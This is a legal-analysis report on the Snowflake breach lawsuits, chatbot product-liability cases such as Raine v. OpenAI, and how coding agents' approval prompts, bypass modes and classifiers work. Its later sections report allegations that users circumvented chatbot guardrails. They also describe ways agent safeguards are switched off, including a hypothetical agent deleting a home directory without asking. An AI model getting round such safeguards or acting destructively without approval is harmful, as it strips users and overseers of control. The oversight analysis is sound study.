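Snowflake stores and analyses data for large companies. In spring 2024, thieves logged in to some of its customers' accounts and downloaded data. The security firm Mandiant investigated, and BTW Media summarises its findings. In every incident Mandiant handled directly, the thieves had used a customer's stolen login details. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own corporate systems.

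Malicious software had collected the passwords from computers that did not belong to Snowflake, including contractors' machines also used for personal activities. Some passwords still worked years after they were stolen. The accounts did not use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The customers had also not restricted which networks people could connect from, and Snowflake allowed connections from anywhere by default. The thieves copied the data using the database's ordinary export functions. Encryption did not protect the data, because Snowflake decrypts it for anyone who logs in with the right permissions.

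Snowflake offered MFA but left customers to arrange it, which may have been harder than it sounds, even for a careful customer. ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA* reported that Snowflake did not let administrators require MFA until two months after the breach. Before that, administrators could ask employees to enrol, or could send their logins through an outside identity service with its own checks, but they apparently had no built-in setting to make Snowflake's MFA compulsory.

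Snowflake had overlooked the same protection on some of its own accounts. In a statement quoted in Cloud Security Alliance's *Breach Debrief*, the company said that a thief had been able to enter a former employee's demo accounts because MFA did not cover them. The accounts held no sensitive data and were not connected to Snowflake's main systems. The lapse did little harm, but it shows that even a company that sells MFA can easily miss an account when the protection is not automatic.

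### How many customers and people

BTW Media explains that about 165 is the number of potentially exposed organisations that received a notification, not the number of confirmed victims. Other news reports are often less careful and say that thieves stole data from at least 165 organisations.

The number of people affected is even less certain. The plaintiffs allege more than 500 million, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation* page. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reported that the thieves took 560 million customer records from Ticketmaster alone, but one person can have several records. The software company Hexnode attributes a lower figure of at least 100 million people to the US Justice Department, which does not contradict the others because it is a minimum.

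### Snowflake changes the default

Snowflake tightened its settings in stages. In July 2024 it announced tools that let administrators require MFA and check who was complying (Snowflake, 2024). It also began prompting users without MFA to turn it on. In September it announced that human users in accounts created from October onwards would have to use MFA by default. New or changed passwords would need at least 14 characters instead of 8. In December it said it would automatically disable working customer passwords that had leaked onto criminal markets.

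The October change left two gaps. It did not apply to service users, the logins that programs use to connect to each other, because a program cannot answer a prompt on a phone. Service users can use cryptographic keys instead of passwords. The change also covered only new customer accounts, while the thieves had exploited existing ones. A company that had been with Snowflake for years could therefore still have employees who logged in with just a password.

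The new default would also help Snowflake in a future lawsuit, because a new customer has to deliberately exempt its users to go without MFA. BD is in a better position than Omnicell for the same reason.

Current plaintiffs can make only limited use of Snowflake's October 2024 change to requiring MFA by default. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using later improvements to prove negligence or an earlier defect. But a judge may admit such evidence if the defendant disputes that the precaution was feasible. If Snowflake argued that it could not have required MFA by default in early 2024, the plaintiffs could try to show jurors the October change.

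### The customers settled first

In October 2024 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges that decides where related lawsuits go, sent the cases to Judge Brian Morris in Montana. teiss' *Judicial panel transfers Snowflake data breach cases to District of Montana* notes that the panel rejected suggestions to split the cases by Snowflake customer. The panel expected Snowflake's security practices to be "a particularly important issue in all actions".

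So far, the known settlement money has come from Snowflake's customers. Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025) reported that the car parts retailer Advance Auto Parts would pay $10 million and the department store group Neiman Marcus $3.5 million. Judge Morris of the US District Court for the District of Montana approved both settlements in October 2025. In December, the court's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) permanently ended the Advance Auto group's claims against Snowflake, at the joint request of Snowflake and the plaintiffs. Judge Morris dismissed the Neiman Marcus group's claims against Snowflake on the same day.

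AT&T's $177 million settlement is much larger, but it covers the Snowflake theft and a separate incident. Law360's *AT&T Users' Attys Score $59M, $177M Data Breach Deal OK'd* reported that a federal judge in Texas gave the deal final approval.

These payments don't show that the customers were more to blame than Snowflake. A retailer has a direct relationship with the people whose data it collected, which makes it an easier target for a lawsuit, and it may settle early to protect its reputation. The settlements also produced no findings on how to divide the fault.

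Ticketmaster has continued to litigate. In 2026 Judge Morris ordered it to hand over material about its cybersecurity spending and its investigation of the breach, and fined it $5,000 for "discovery abuses", according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*. In 2020 a court made Capital One disclose the outside investigation of its breach. Such records can show whether a company knew that a protection was off and accepted the risk, or never checked.

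### Does the provider owe strangers anything?

A negligence claim fails unless the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions for that person's benefit. Snowflake had contracts with Ticketmaster and AT&T but generally not with their customers. If Snowflake owed those customers no duty, their negligence claims against it would fail even if it had been careless in choosing its default.

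In late October 2025, Judge Morris refused to dismiss most of the claims. *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (Grande, 2025) reported that negligence and other claims would continue against Snowflake, Ticketmaster and the online lender LendingTree. *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (MLex, 2025) adds that claims under California's privacy law and the consumer protection laws of Montana and Massachusetts survived.

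Two other groups of plaintiffs can also proceed against Snowflake. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that parents and students from Los Angeles, whose school district used Snowflake, can pursue negligence and consumer protection claims. Snowflake's attempt to dismiss claims by financial institutions largely failed. The ruling on the students' claims is particularly relevant to bystanders, because students are far removed from the choice of security settings.

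The plaintiffs in a later shareholder lawsuit say that Snowflake denied owing a duty to protect against the breach and that the court rejected its arguments. But at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Judge Morris has not found that Snowflake was negligent, and the litigation was still pending in May 2026.

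Other federal courts have also let people sue a technology company that their own school, hospital or bank had chosen:

- In October 2024 a California judge found that consumers had plausibly alleged a duty by Accellion, which made a file transfer product. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024) describes their claim that the product had security vulnerabilities.
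- A South Carolina judge reached a similar conclusion about a cloud company that stored data for health and education institutions, as described in The WBK Firm's *Consumers' Negligence Claims Survive in Data Breach Class Action Against Cloud Provider*.
- In Massachusetts, negligence claims over the MOVEit file transfer tool are proceeding against both its vendor and companies that used it, according to Grande (2025), in *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame*.

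The Accellion case involved an alleged flaw in the product, which makes it easier to blame the vendor. Snowflake's software apparently worked as designed, and the complaint is mostly about an optional protection. The Montana rulings are therefore closer to a dispute over an AI product's settings. Like the Target litigation, they show that the economic loss rule does not always stop a data claim at the outset.

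### "The customer chose the setting"

Snowflake's best argument is that its customers had far more control over these accounts than it did. They decided who got a login, how much data each person could see, and when to cancel a contractor's access. They knew which tables held sensitive personal information and where their employees worked, and could have blocked connections from elsewhere. Any of several precautions might have prevented a theft or made it much smaller.

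Many of these customers were large companies with their own security staff. They resemble the knowledgeable bus company in *Scarangella*, although that test also requires that the product be reasonably safe without the optional feature in some normal uses. A password alone might be enough protection for a database of public weather records, but it is harder to defend for a database of millions of customers' details.

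Customers can also have good reasons to delay a new security requirement. If a provider suddenly demands MFA everywhere, it can lock out an administrator during an emergency or stop an automated payroll job. A provider doesn't know which old accounts a business still depends on. Snowflake could say that it left the timing to customers because they would suffer from a mistake.

This argument is strongest against the customer. If Ticketmaster sued Snowflake for its own losses, Snowflake could point to the contract and to Ticketmaster's failure to use MFA. But a ticket buyer neither agreed to that contract nor chose to go without MFA. Ticketmaster's carelessness may reduce Snowflake's share of the blame, but it does not show that Snowflake owed the ticket buyer nothing.

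It also assumes that the company chose to go without MFA. A company that considered MFA and rejected it did decide to accept the risk. But a company may instead have asked everyone to enrol and failed to notice that a contractor had not done so, a mistake that a compulsory setting would have prevented.

### The provider chose the default

The opposing view is that a provider should expect customers to leave settings alone and should choose defaults accordingly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes this position in guidance first published with other agencies in 2023. A product that is "secure by default" can resist common attacks as delivered, without extra charges or complicated configuration. CISA compares these protections to the seat belts that come with every new car.

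The guidance does not forbid off switches, but it recommends that products make customers acutely aware that departing from a safe default increases their risk. Many vendors publish "hardening guides", which list the settings a customer should change to make a product safe. CISA would prefer that products start out safe and come with "loosening guides", which explain the danger of relaxing each setting. A customer who changes nothing would then be protected rather than exposed.

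CISA also asks software makers to sign a voluntary pledge with measurable goals, including greater use of MFA. Snowflake announced in July 2024 that it had signed. Neither the guidance nor the pledge creates a right to sue, but a plaintiff could cite the guidance, which predates the thefts, to show that a safer default was already a familiar idea. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes secure default settings a legal requirement.

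Snowflake also had information that its customers lacked. Its login system recorded whether users signed in with a second factor, so it could have identified important accounts that relied on passwords alone. It could also compare activity across all its customers and detect a pattern at dozens of companies when one retailer might see only a single odd login. A large provider is also better able than most customers to search criminal markets for stolen passwords, as Snowflake later decided to do.

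BTW Media argues that the provider has a duty to reduce a repeated danger across its whole service, and that referring each customer to the manual is not enough. The argument is persuasive for multi-factor authentication (MFA), because the danger was well known and a safer default was available. It is less persuasive for network restrictions. Snowflake can't know which offices, contractors and home connections a customer considers legitimate, so a strict default could make the product unusable until the customer configured it.

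Causation is also easier to prove here than in a case about safety confirmations, where a user with approval fatigue might have approved the harmful action anyway. A thief who has only a password normally can't produce the code on an employee's phone. Thieves can sometimes get around MFA, for example by stealing the token that keeps a user logged in, but the attacks Mandiant described were much simpler.

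Snowflake also cannot easily put all the blame on the thieves. Their crimes were deliberate but foreseeable, since MFA exists to prevent theft with stolen passwords.

### Exceptions that somebody has to own

A provider can protect old accounts without locking everyone out. BTW Media suggests that the provider first show administrators which users would lose access under a new rule, then introduce the rule gradually. A customer that needs more time could get an exception with a named owner and an expiry date. The provider should then be able to sort risky accounts into three groups: those the customer has fixed, those it has deliberately exempted, and those nobody has taken responsibility for.

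These distinctions would be useful in court. A signed exemption strengthens the provider's defence. If an account has gone unprotected for years without explanation, the customer looks careless, but so does a provider that knew and did nothing.

An AI company could apply the same method to agents that run without safety confirmations. If a hospital group has 400 such agents and the vendor can see that 30 of them have access to live patient records, the vendor could ask an administrator to approve those 30 by name and renew the approval every three months. This would take little effort and would not affect the other 370. A vendor whose product runs entirely on the customer's computers and sends no data back would know much less, and a court should expect less of it.

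### Telling customers that security is their job

On 22 May 2026 a shareholder sued Snowflake and several of its executives in California. The D&O Diary's *Cybersecurity-Related Securities Suit Hits Cloud Data Storage Company* (2026) describes the complaint, which covers people who bought the company's securities between May 2023 and June 2024. It alleges that Snowflake gave investors the impression that customers were handling security when many could not, partly because Snowflake's own system made MFA hard to adopt. It calls the company's statements about customer responsibility misleading "half-truths".

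The D&O Diary, a blog about lawsuits against companies and their directors, is sceptical of the shareholder's suit. It was filed almost two years after the breach, and its security allegations follow a long list of complaints about discounts, competition and spending. Even by the shareholder's account, the weaknesses that let the thieves in seem to have been on the customers' side.

The theory is still relevant to the shared responsibility model, because a provider that gives customers a duty has to give them a practical way to carry it out. If an AI vendor's terms make the deployer responsible for supervising an agent, but the deployer's administrators cannot stop employees from turning off confirmations, the deployer has a good answer when the vendor blames it.

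A company also has to show that people agreed to its terms. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Montana, held that LendingTree and its insurance comparison subsidiary could not force a plaintiff into private arbitration. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* explains that the design of their websites prevented "mutual assent" to the terms. The ruling did not address who was at fault for the breach, but an AI vendor could have a similar problem proving that a user accepted a risk if its terms are easy to miss. Terms presented in a separate dialog with a clear "accept" button, like the one in Claude Code, should be easier to enforce against the person who clicked it.

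## Chatbot lawsuits: is AI a product, and is the user's misuse a defence?

The Snowflake plaintiffs complain about a protection that was off, but in some chatbot lawsuits the protection was on and the vendor says the user got around it. The best-known example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a 16-year-old blame ChatGPT for his suicide. But much of product liability law applies only if a chatbot is a "product", and a federal judge in Florida had to consider that question first, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

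### What depends on the word "product"

If software counts as a product, its maker can face strict liability, which can decide a close case in California. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the harm, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Software companies have mostly avoided strict liability because courts treated software as a service. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that disputes over software generally fell under contract law, based on the agreement users must accept before using it.

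A plaintiff can win in negligence even if the court decides the software is not a product. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them continue. In March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms.

### The Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with AI characters, some of which imitate fictional people. Setzer became intensely attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

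The defendants argued that the app was a service. Courts had often refused to treat ideas and words as products, for example in a case about the game Dungeons & Dragons. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had held that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff in that case was hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted, so the claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed.

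Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida drew the same line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Garcia complained both about what the characters had said to her son and about the app's design, which did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and made the characters imitate human mannerisms. Judge Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app".

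By this test, an off switch for an agent's safety confirmations should count as part of a product, because a claim about the switch concerns what the program does before it deletes a file, not an opinion it expressed. If the same agent gave someone bad tax advice, a claim about the advice itself would be harder to treat as a product claim.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim. Judge Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. On negligence, she found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control that risk.

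Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and helped integrate its models into the app. Judge Conway let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, but said that merely publishing similar technology would not have been enough. A company that supplies a model and helps build it into someone else's agent could face a similar claim if the agent's safeguards are defective.

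Like the Snowflake rulings, these were preliminary. In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. In January 2026 Garcia settled with all of them, and ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the settlement papers did not include the terms and that the settlements still needed judges' approval. No jury heard Garcia's evidence and no appeals court reviewed the decision, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

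### One feature at a time

Later rulings have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, but Judge Conway's method has support elsewhere. In 2023 a federal judge in California had already examined social media platforms feature by feature and allowed some product claims to proceed. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, conclude that courts are asking whether a particular feature works like a part of an ordinary product, such as a safety mechanism. A plaintiff may therefore not have to prove that software in general is a product. Some bills would settle the matter by declaring AI a product.

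Ulmer and colleagues also describe an invented case in which an app has filters and other safeguards but leaves them off by default, because the company's data show that people use the app less when they notice them. The company blames the user's choices. The injured person's lawyer tells the jury, "They didn't have to design it this way." Ulmer and colleagues expect the injured person's argument to be more persuasive. This is a prediction by practising lawyers rather than trial evidence, but the verdict against Tesla suggests that jurors can accept such an argument even when they put most of the blame on the user.

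### Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence and strict liability. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), calls it the first wrongful death lawsuit against the company. The parents argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

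They also allege that a safer design was available. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI could hardly argue that the technique was infeasible. But a request for song lyrics is easier to refuse, because an abrupt refusal might leave someone in distress worse off.

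OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards. In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint quoted his chats selectively and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

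In February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the case with eleven others, which OpenAI had supported and the Raines had opposed, and paused all twelve until a judge was assigned to manage them (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December 2026 there were 33 lawsuits, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central issue (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

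### Four defences that are easy to confuse

"He misused it" can mean several things in law, with very different consequences for what OpenAI would owe.

Misuse could defeat the product liability claim completely, but in California only if it was both unforeseeable and the sole cause of the harm. The Raines have a strong argument that any misuse was foreseeable. A company that builds safeguards for conversations about self-harm expects those conversations, and if its terms forbid users from bypassing the safeguards, it expects some users to try.

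Comparative fault is easier to prove because the user's conduct can be foreseeable and still careless, but proving it would only reduce the award. The Raines can reply that California holds a child to the standard of a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience, not that of an adult. They can also argue that a safeguard for people in crisis has to work for people who are not thinking clearly.

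A breach of the terms of use is a contract matter. OpenAI could rely on any clause that limits its liability, but Adam was a minor, and California's Family Code lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most contracts. The terms may still help OpenAI show that Adam knew he was breaking a rule. The Raines could answer that a written rule is a weak precaution if the product does little to enforce it. An adult programmer who accepts a clear dialog before switching off an agent's confirmations would find it much harder to escape the agreement.

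OpenAI's remaining defence is that ChatGPT did not cause the death. This defence does not depend on Adam having done anything wrong, and it would defeat the negligence claim as well. His earlier suicidal thoughts are serious evidence for it. His parents can respond that, as in *Benavides*, the design need only be a substantial factor in the death, not its sole cause. They would still have to persuade jurors that a safer design would probably have made a difference.

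The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that the safeguard worked and that Adam ignored it, as prescribers ignore most drug allergy alerts. But they also suggest that ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. Tesla's record of George McGee's 23 strikeouts similarly supported both sides.

### When the user hurts someone else

These defences are much weaker when the injured person never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Two lawsuits blame ChatGPT, one in state court over her death and one in federal court over his. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue alongside the state one because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

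OpenAI could try to reduce an award to Soelberg's estate by his share of the blame, but it could not hold his conduct against his mother, Adams, who had not used the chatbot and was not bound by its terms. It could still argue that Soelberg was the real cause of her death, or that he should bear most of the loss.

In such cases a vendor is more likely to argue that it owed the victim no duty. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. That argument depends heavily on what the company knew. Lawsuits that Edelson filed over another shooting allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify the Canadian police about a user, closed the account, and did nothing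 when the user opened a second one. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police.

### Getting around a safeguard is different from switching it off

When a user switches off a safety confirmation in the settings, there is fairly clear evidence that the user chose to do so, which helps the vendor, and that the vendor offered the choice, which helps the user. A user who circumvents a safeguard was offered no such choice and looks more blameworthy for working against it.

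But a chatbot user who gets past a safeguard usually hasn't altered the product. In *Robinson*, the moulding machine's gate was sound until the customer cut a hole in it, whereas a chatbot user only types, which is how the product is meant to be used. OpenAI can argue that a user used deception to get past the safeguard, but it would struggle to call this a substantial modification. The plaintiff can argue that the safeguard was never sound if ordinary typing could get past it.

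A vendor that hosts its chatbot keeps control of it. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for all its users at once, whereas Reed-Prentice could not repair its gate remotely. Calling the chatbot a service may help a vendor against strict liability, but it also implies that the vendor has a continuing opportunity to fix failures it knows about, and Judge Conway based the duty of care in *Garcia* partly on control of the risk.

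Plaintiffs therefore want to show that vendors knew about the dangers. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it had made unfounded claims about its products' safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints describe some guardrails (built-in limits on what the chatbot will do) as easy to circumvent, and cite whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. These are allegations, and a vendor may know that a filter sometimes fails without knowing how to build a better one. A stricter filter might also refuse to help a novelist or a worried parent. The case against a vendor is much stronger if it knew about a particular weakness, had a practical remedy and did not use it.

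### How well should a guardrail work?

No guardrail stops everything, so courts need a way to decide which failures count as defects. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that the test in the Restatement (Third) of Torts is wrong for AI. Under that test, a product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, and the same idea extends to malfunctions.

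Holding a company strictly liable when its product departs from its intended design works for an airbag, which is designed to inflate when sensors detect certain physical conditions. If the airbag does that and a passenger is still hurt, it has not departed from its design. But developers typically give AI safety measures a goal, such as "filter harmful content", so the product departs from its intended design whenever harmful content gets through. The company would then be strictly liable for every failure of a safeguard it had chosen to add, however careful it had been. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises companies for trying to make their products safer. The Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint in Tesla's appeal, but Geistfeld also proposes a replacement rule.

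He would ask whether the guardrail performed more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers adequately warned about a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to remove every risk, so one harmful answer would not automatically prove a defect. He bases this test on what he considers the original meaning of the Restatement's second edition, which he reads as a kind of warranty that companies cannot disclaim by contract.

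The proposal would suit safety confirmations fairly well. A developer who accepts a clear warning and turns on bypass mode should expect some unwanted edits. But if the vendor says the agent will still ask before deleting the developer's home directory, and the agent deletes it without asking, the product has failed to do what the developer was entitled to expect.

Its weakness is that it depends heavily on the warning. A vendor could lower everyone's expectations by announcing that its safeguards may fail at any time, so courts would have to insist that an adequate warning explain which failures are likely and how serious they could be. By that standard, ChatGPT's messages urging Adam Raine to seek help were not warnings about the product, because they did not tell him or his parents that the safeguard might fail. It is also unclear whose expectations should count when the victim is someone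 like Suzanne Adams, who received no warning.

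## How AI agents ask for approval, and how often users stop being asked

Geistfeld's test depends on what a vendor leads people to expect from a safeguard. With coding agents, those expectations vary by product, setting and version, so a court would first have to work out what the safeguard should have done before the harmful command ran.

### From proposal to execution

To delete a file, a language model has to request a command, and an ordinary program decides whether to run it. Suppose an agent in Claude Code requests a command to upload code to a shared repository. According to Anthropic, the program first checks for rules about that command. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule normally makes the program ask the user for approval, and an allow rule normally lets it run. If no rule matches, the permission mode determines what happens. In manual mode, the program would ask the user to approve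 the upload. In auto mode, it approves read-only actions and most edits in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a second model that reviews actions in the user's place.

In Manual mode, a prompt about a terminal command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and ends routine prompts for the rest of the session. A user may choose it mainly to get back to work. That choice would be far less deliberate than the "well-considered decision" that protected the bus manufacturer in *Scarangella*.

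When a script starts Claude Code, there may be nobody present to answer approval requests. If the script doesn't choose a mode, the program denies any action that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance. A script can also start the program in bypass mode, in which case the dialog about accepting responsibility never appears.

An approved command may still run inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats the sandbox in its coding agent, Codex, as a separate control from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask for permission. A user can turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox, which limits the agent whether or not anyone is paying attention.

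Instructions typed into the conversation are less reliable than either control. If a user writes "don't push", Claude Code's classifier treats that as a reason to block uploads. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the block can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes the instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

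Claude Code also keeps a transcript of each session on the user's computer, and by default the classifier blocks the agent from altering it. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI's Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*, OpenAI keeps detailed logs meant to help explain why an agent acted, since ordinary security records usually show only what happened. In a lawsuit, the most useful record would show whether a person, a rule or a classifier allowed the command.

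### Four products compared

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Google's Antigravity offer a similar range of settings. Cursor's *Run modes* describes three settings, from a list of pre-approved actions to "Run Everything". Google's *親自體驗 Antigravity CLI*, a walkthrough of the command-line version, lists four, including one that runs commands without asking only inside a sandbox. The English version, *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, shows the agent set to request review, with its sandbox off. The table's warning for Antigravity is Google's label for a similar setting in its editor, as quoted by Agentpedia.

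| Product | Usual starting point | Least restrictive setting | Vendor's warning or description | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A classifier reviews riskier actions | bypassPermissions | Dialog asks the user to accept responsibility | Deny rules and a few prompts |
| Codex | Asks before using the internet or leaving the project folder | Full access | "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior" | No sandbox or approval prompts |
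| Cursor | Pre-approved list, sandbox and classifier | Run Everything | "You accept the risk and want zero prompts" | No sandbox or classifier |
| Antigravity | Requests review; sandbox off | always-proceed | "high autonomy, high risk" | A list of forbidden commands in the editor version |

OpenAI's warning is the most informative of these because it specifies the harm. Jurors would have more information for deciding whether that warning was adequate than they would with a phrase about accepting risk.

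The products also differ in how much effort it takes to stop the prompts. The more steps it takes, the more deliberate the choice looks afterwards, and a user who has completed several can hardly call it an accident. In the ChatGPT desktop app, which shares these modes with Codex, a user must first enable full access in the settings and then select it separately, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user who was still seeing prompts was told in a reply to change settings in four places.

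Users can enable bypass mode only when they start Claude Code. They can then switch modes with a keyboard shortcut. If they have enabled both bypass and auto mode, the shortcut reaches bypass before auto, so a user who means to select auto could stop too early and select bypass. The status bar shows which mode is on, which would also alert a colleague using the same machine if they understood the mode's name.

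Administrators can forbid some of these settings. Anthropic lets them block bypass mode across an organisation, and OpenAI lets business customers list the approval policies and sandbox modes that their staff may use. Cursor has team policies that employees cannot weaken by changing their local files. A deployer that leaves the least restrictive mode available has therefore made its own decision, much as Vanderbilt did when it chose which drugs nurses could take out by override. An organisation can also mark Anthropic's bypass dialog as accepted for its developers, who then never see it. The vendor could then show a court only the organisation's acceptance, not one from the person who ran the agent.

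Vendors also remove settings. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI removed "--full-auto", a Codex option that ran commands inside the sandbox without prompts. OpenAI had never listed the option in the help text, but many people used it in scripts because it was the easiest way to run the agent unattended. Other settings can still produce much the same result. In a lawsuit, though, both sides would need evidence of which version was installed on the day of the accident, because the current manual may describe a different one.

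### How often users stop being asked

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions with a privacy-preserving tool. It compares new and experienced users across all interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

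Anthropic attributes this to growing trust, and partly to users adjusting a product that asked about every action by default. But anyone who reached 750 sessions within those few months was using the tool several times a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to skip prompts from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changed their behaviour.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. jc-aiwiki, an anonymous summary of the study, reports a rise from 5% to about 9%. Some of these users may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise edits they can undo, but it does little good when the agent deletes something in under a second.

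Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) followed in August with more detailed figures:

- Users approved 97% of permission prompts.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.
- 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some terminal commands to run without a prompt.

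Some of those rules turn off nearly all confirmations. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every terminal command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, though it is unclear whether the percentages cover all users or only those with rules. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so an agent allowed to run any Python program can do nearly anything. OpenAI found the same habit among a "sizable minority" of its own staff. Someone who wrote such a rule to avoid prompts about routine tests may not have realised how much it allowed, so the rule is weaker evidence of an informed choice than turning on a mode with "dangerously" in its name.

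Most of these figures describe people who chose to be asked less often. But Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August 2026, and this now applies to ordinary terminal sessions on every plan, so a new user who changes nothing no longer gets routine prompts. If that user's agent destroys a customer's files, Anthropic can't argue that the user switched the confirmations off, and would have to defend its own choice of default.

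### Do people read the prompts?

An approval rate of 97% is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives and still catches most of the dangerous ones in tests.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

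Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The share of dangerous commands that the testers refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Real developers may well do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better to match the classifier.

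The experiment could matter a great deal for causation. If only about one person in seven stops a dangerous command, the claim that the vendor should have shown one more ordinary prompt looks weak unless there is evidence that this user read such prompts. The claim that the vendor should have kept a classifier running looks much stronger. A lawyer for a developer who used bypass mode therefore has more reason to focus on the missing automatic check than on the missing prompt.

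Users do pay attention to some approval requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than command prompts and concern how the work will be done, which users care about. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the rejection rate supports a design that asks a few important questions instead of many small ones.

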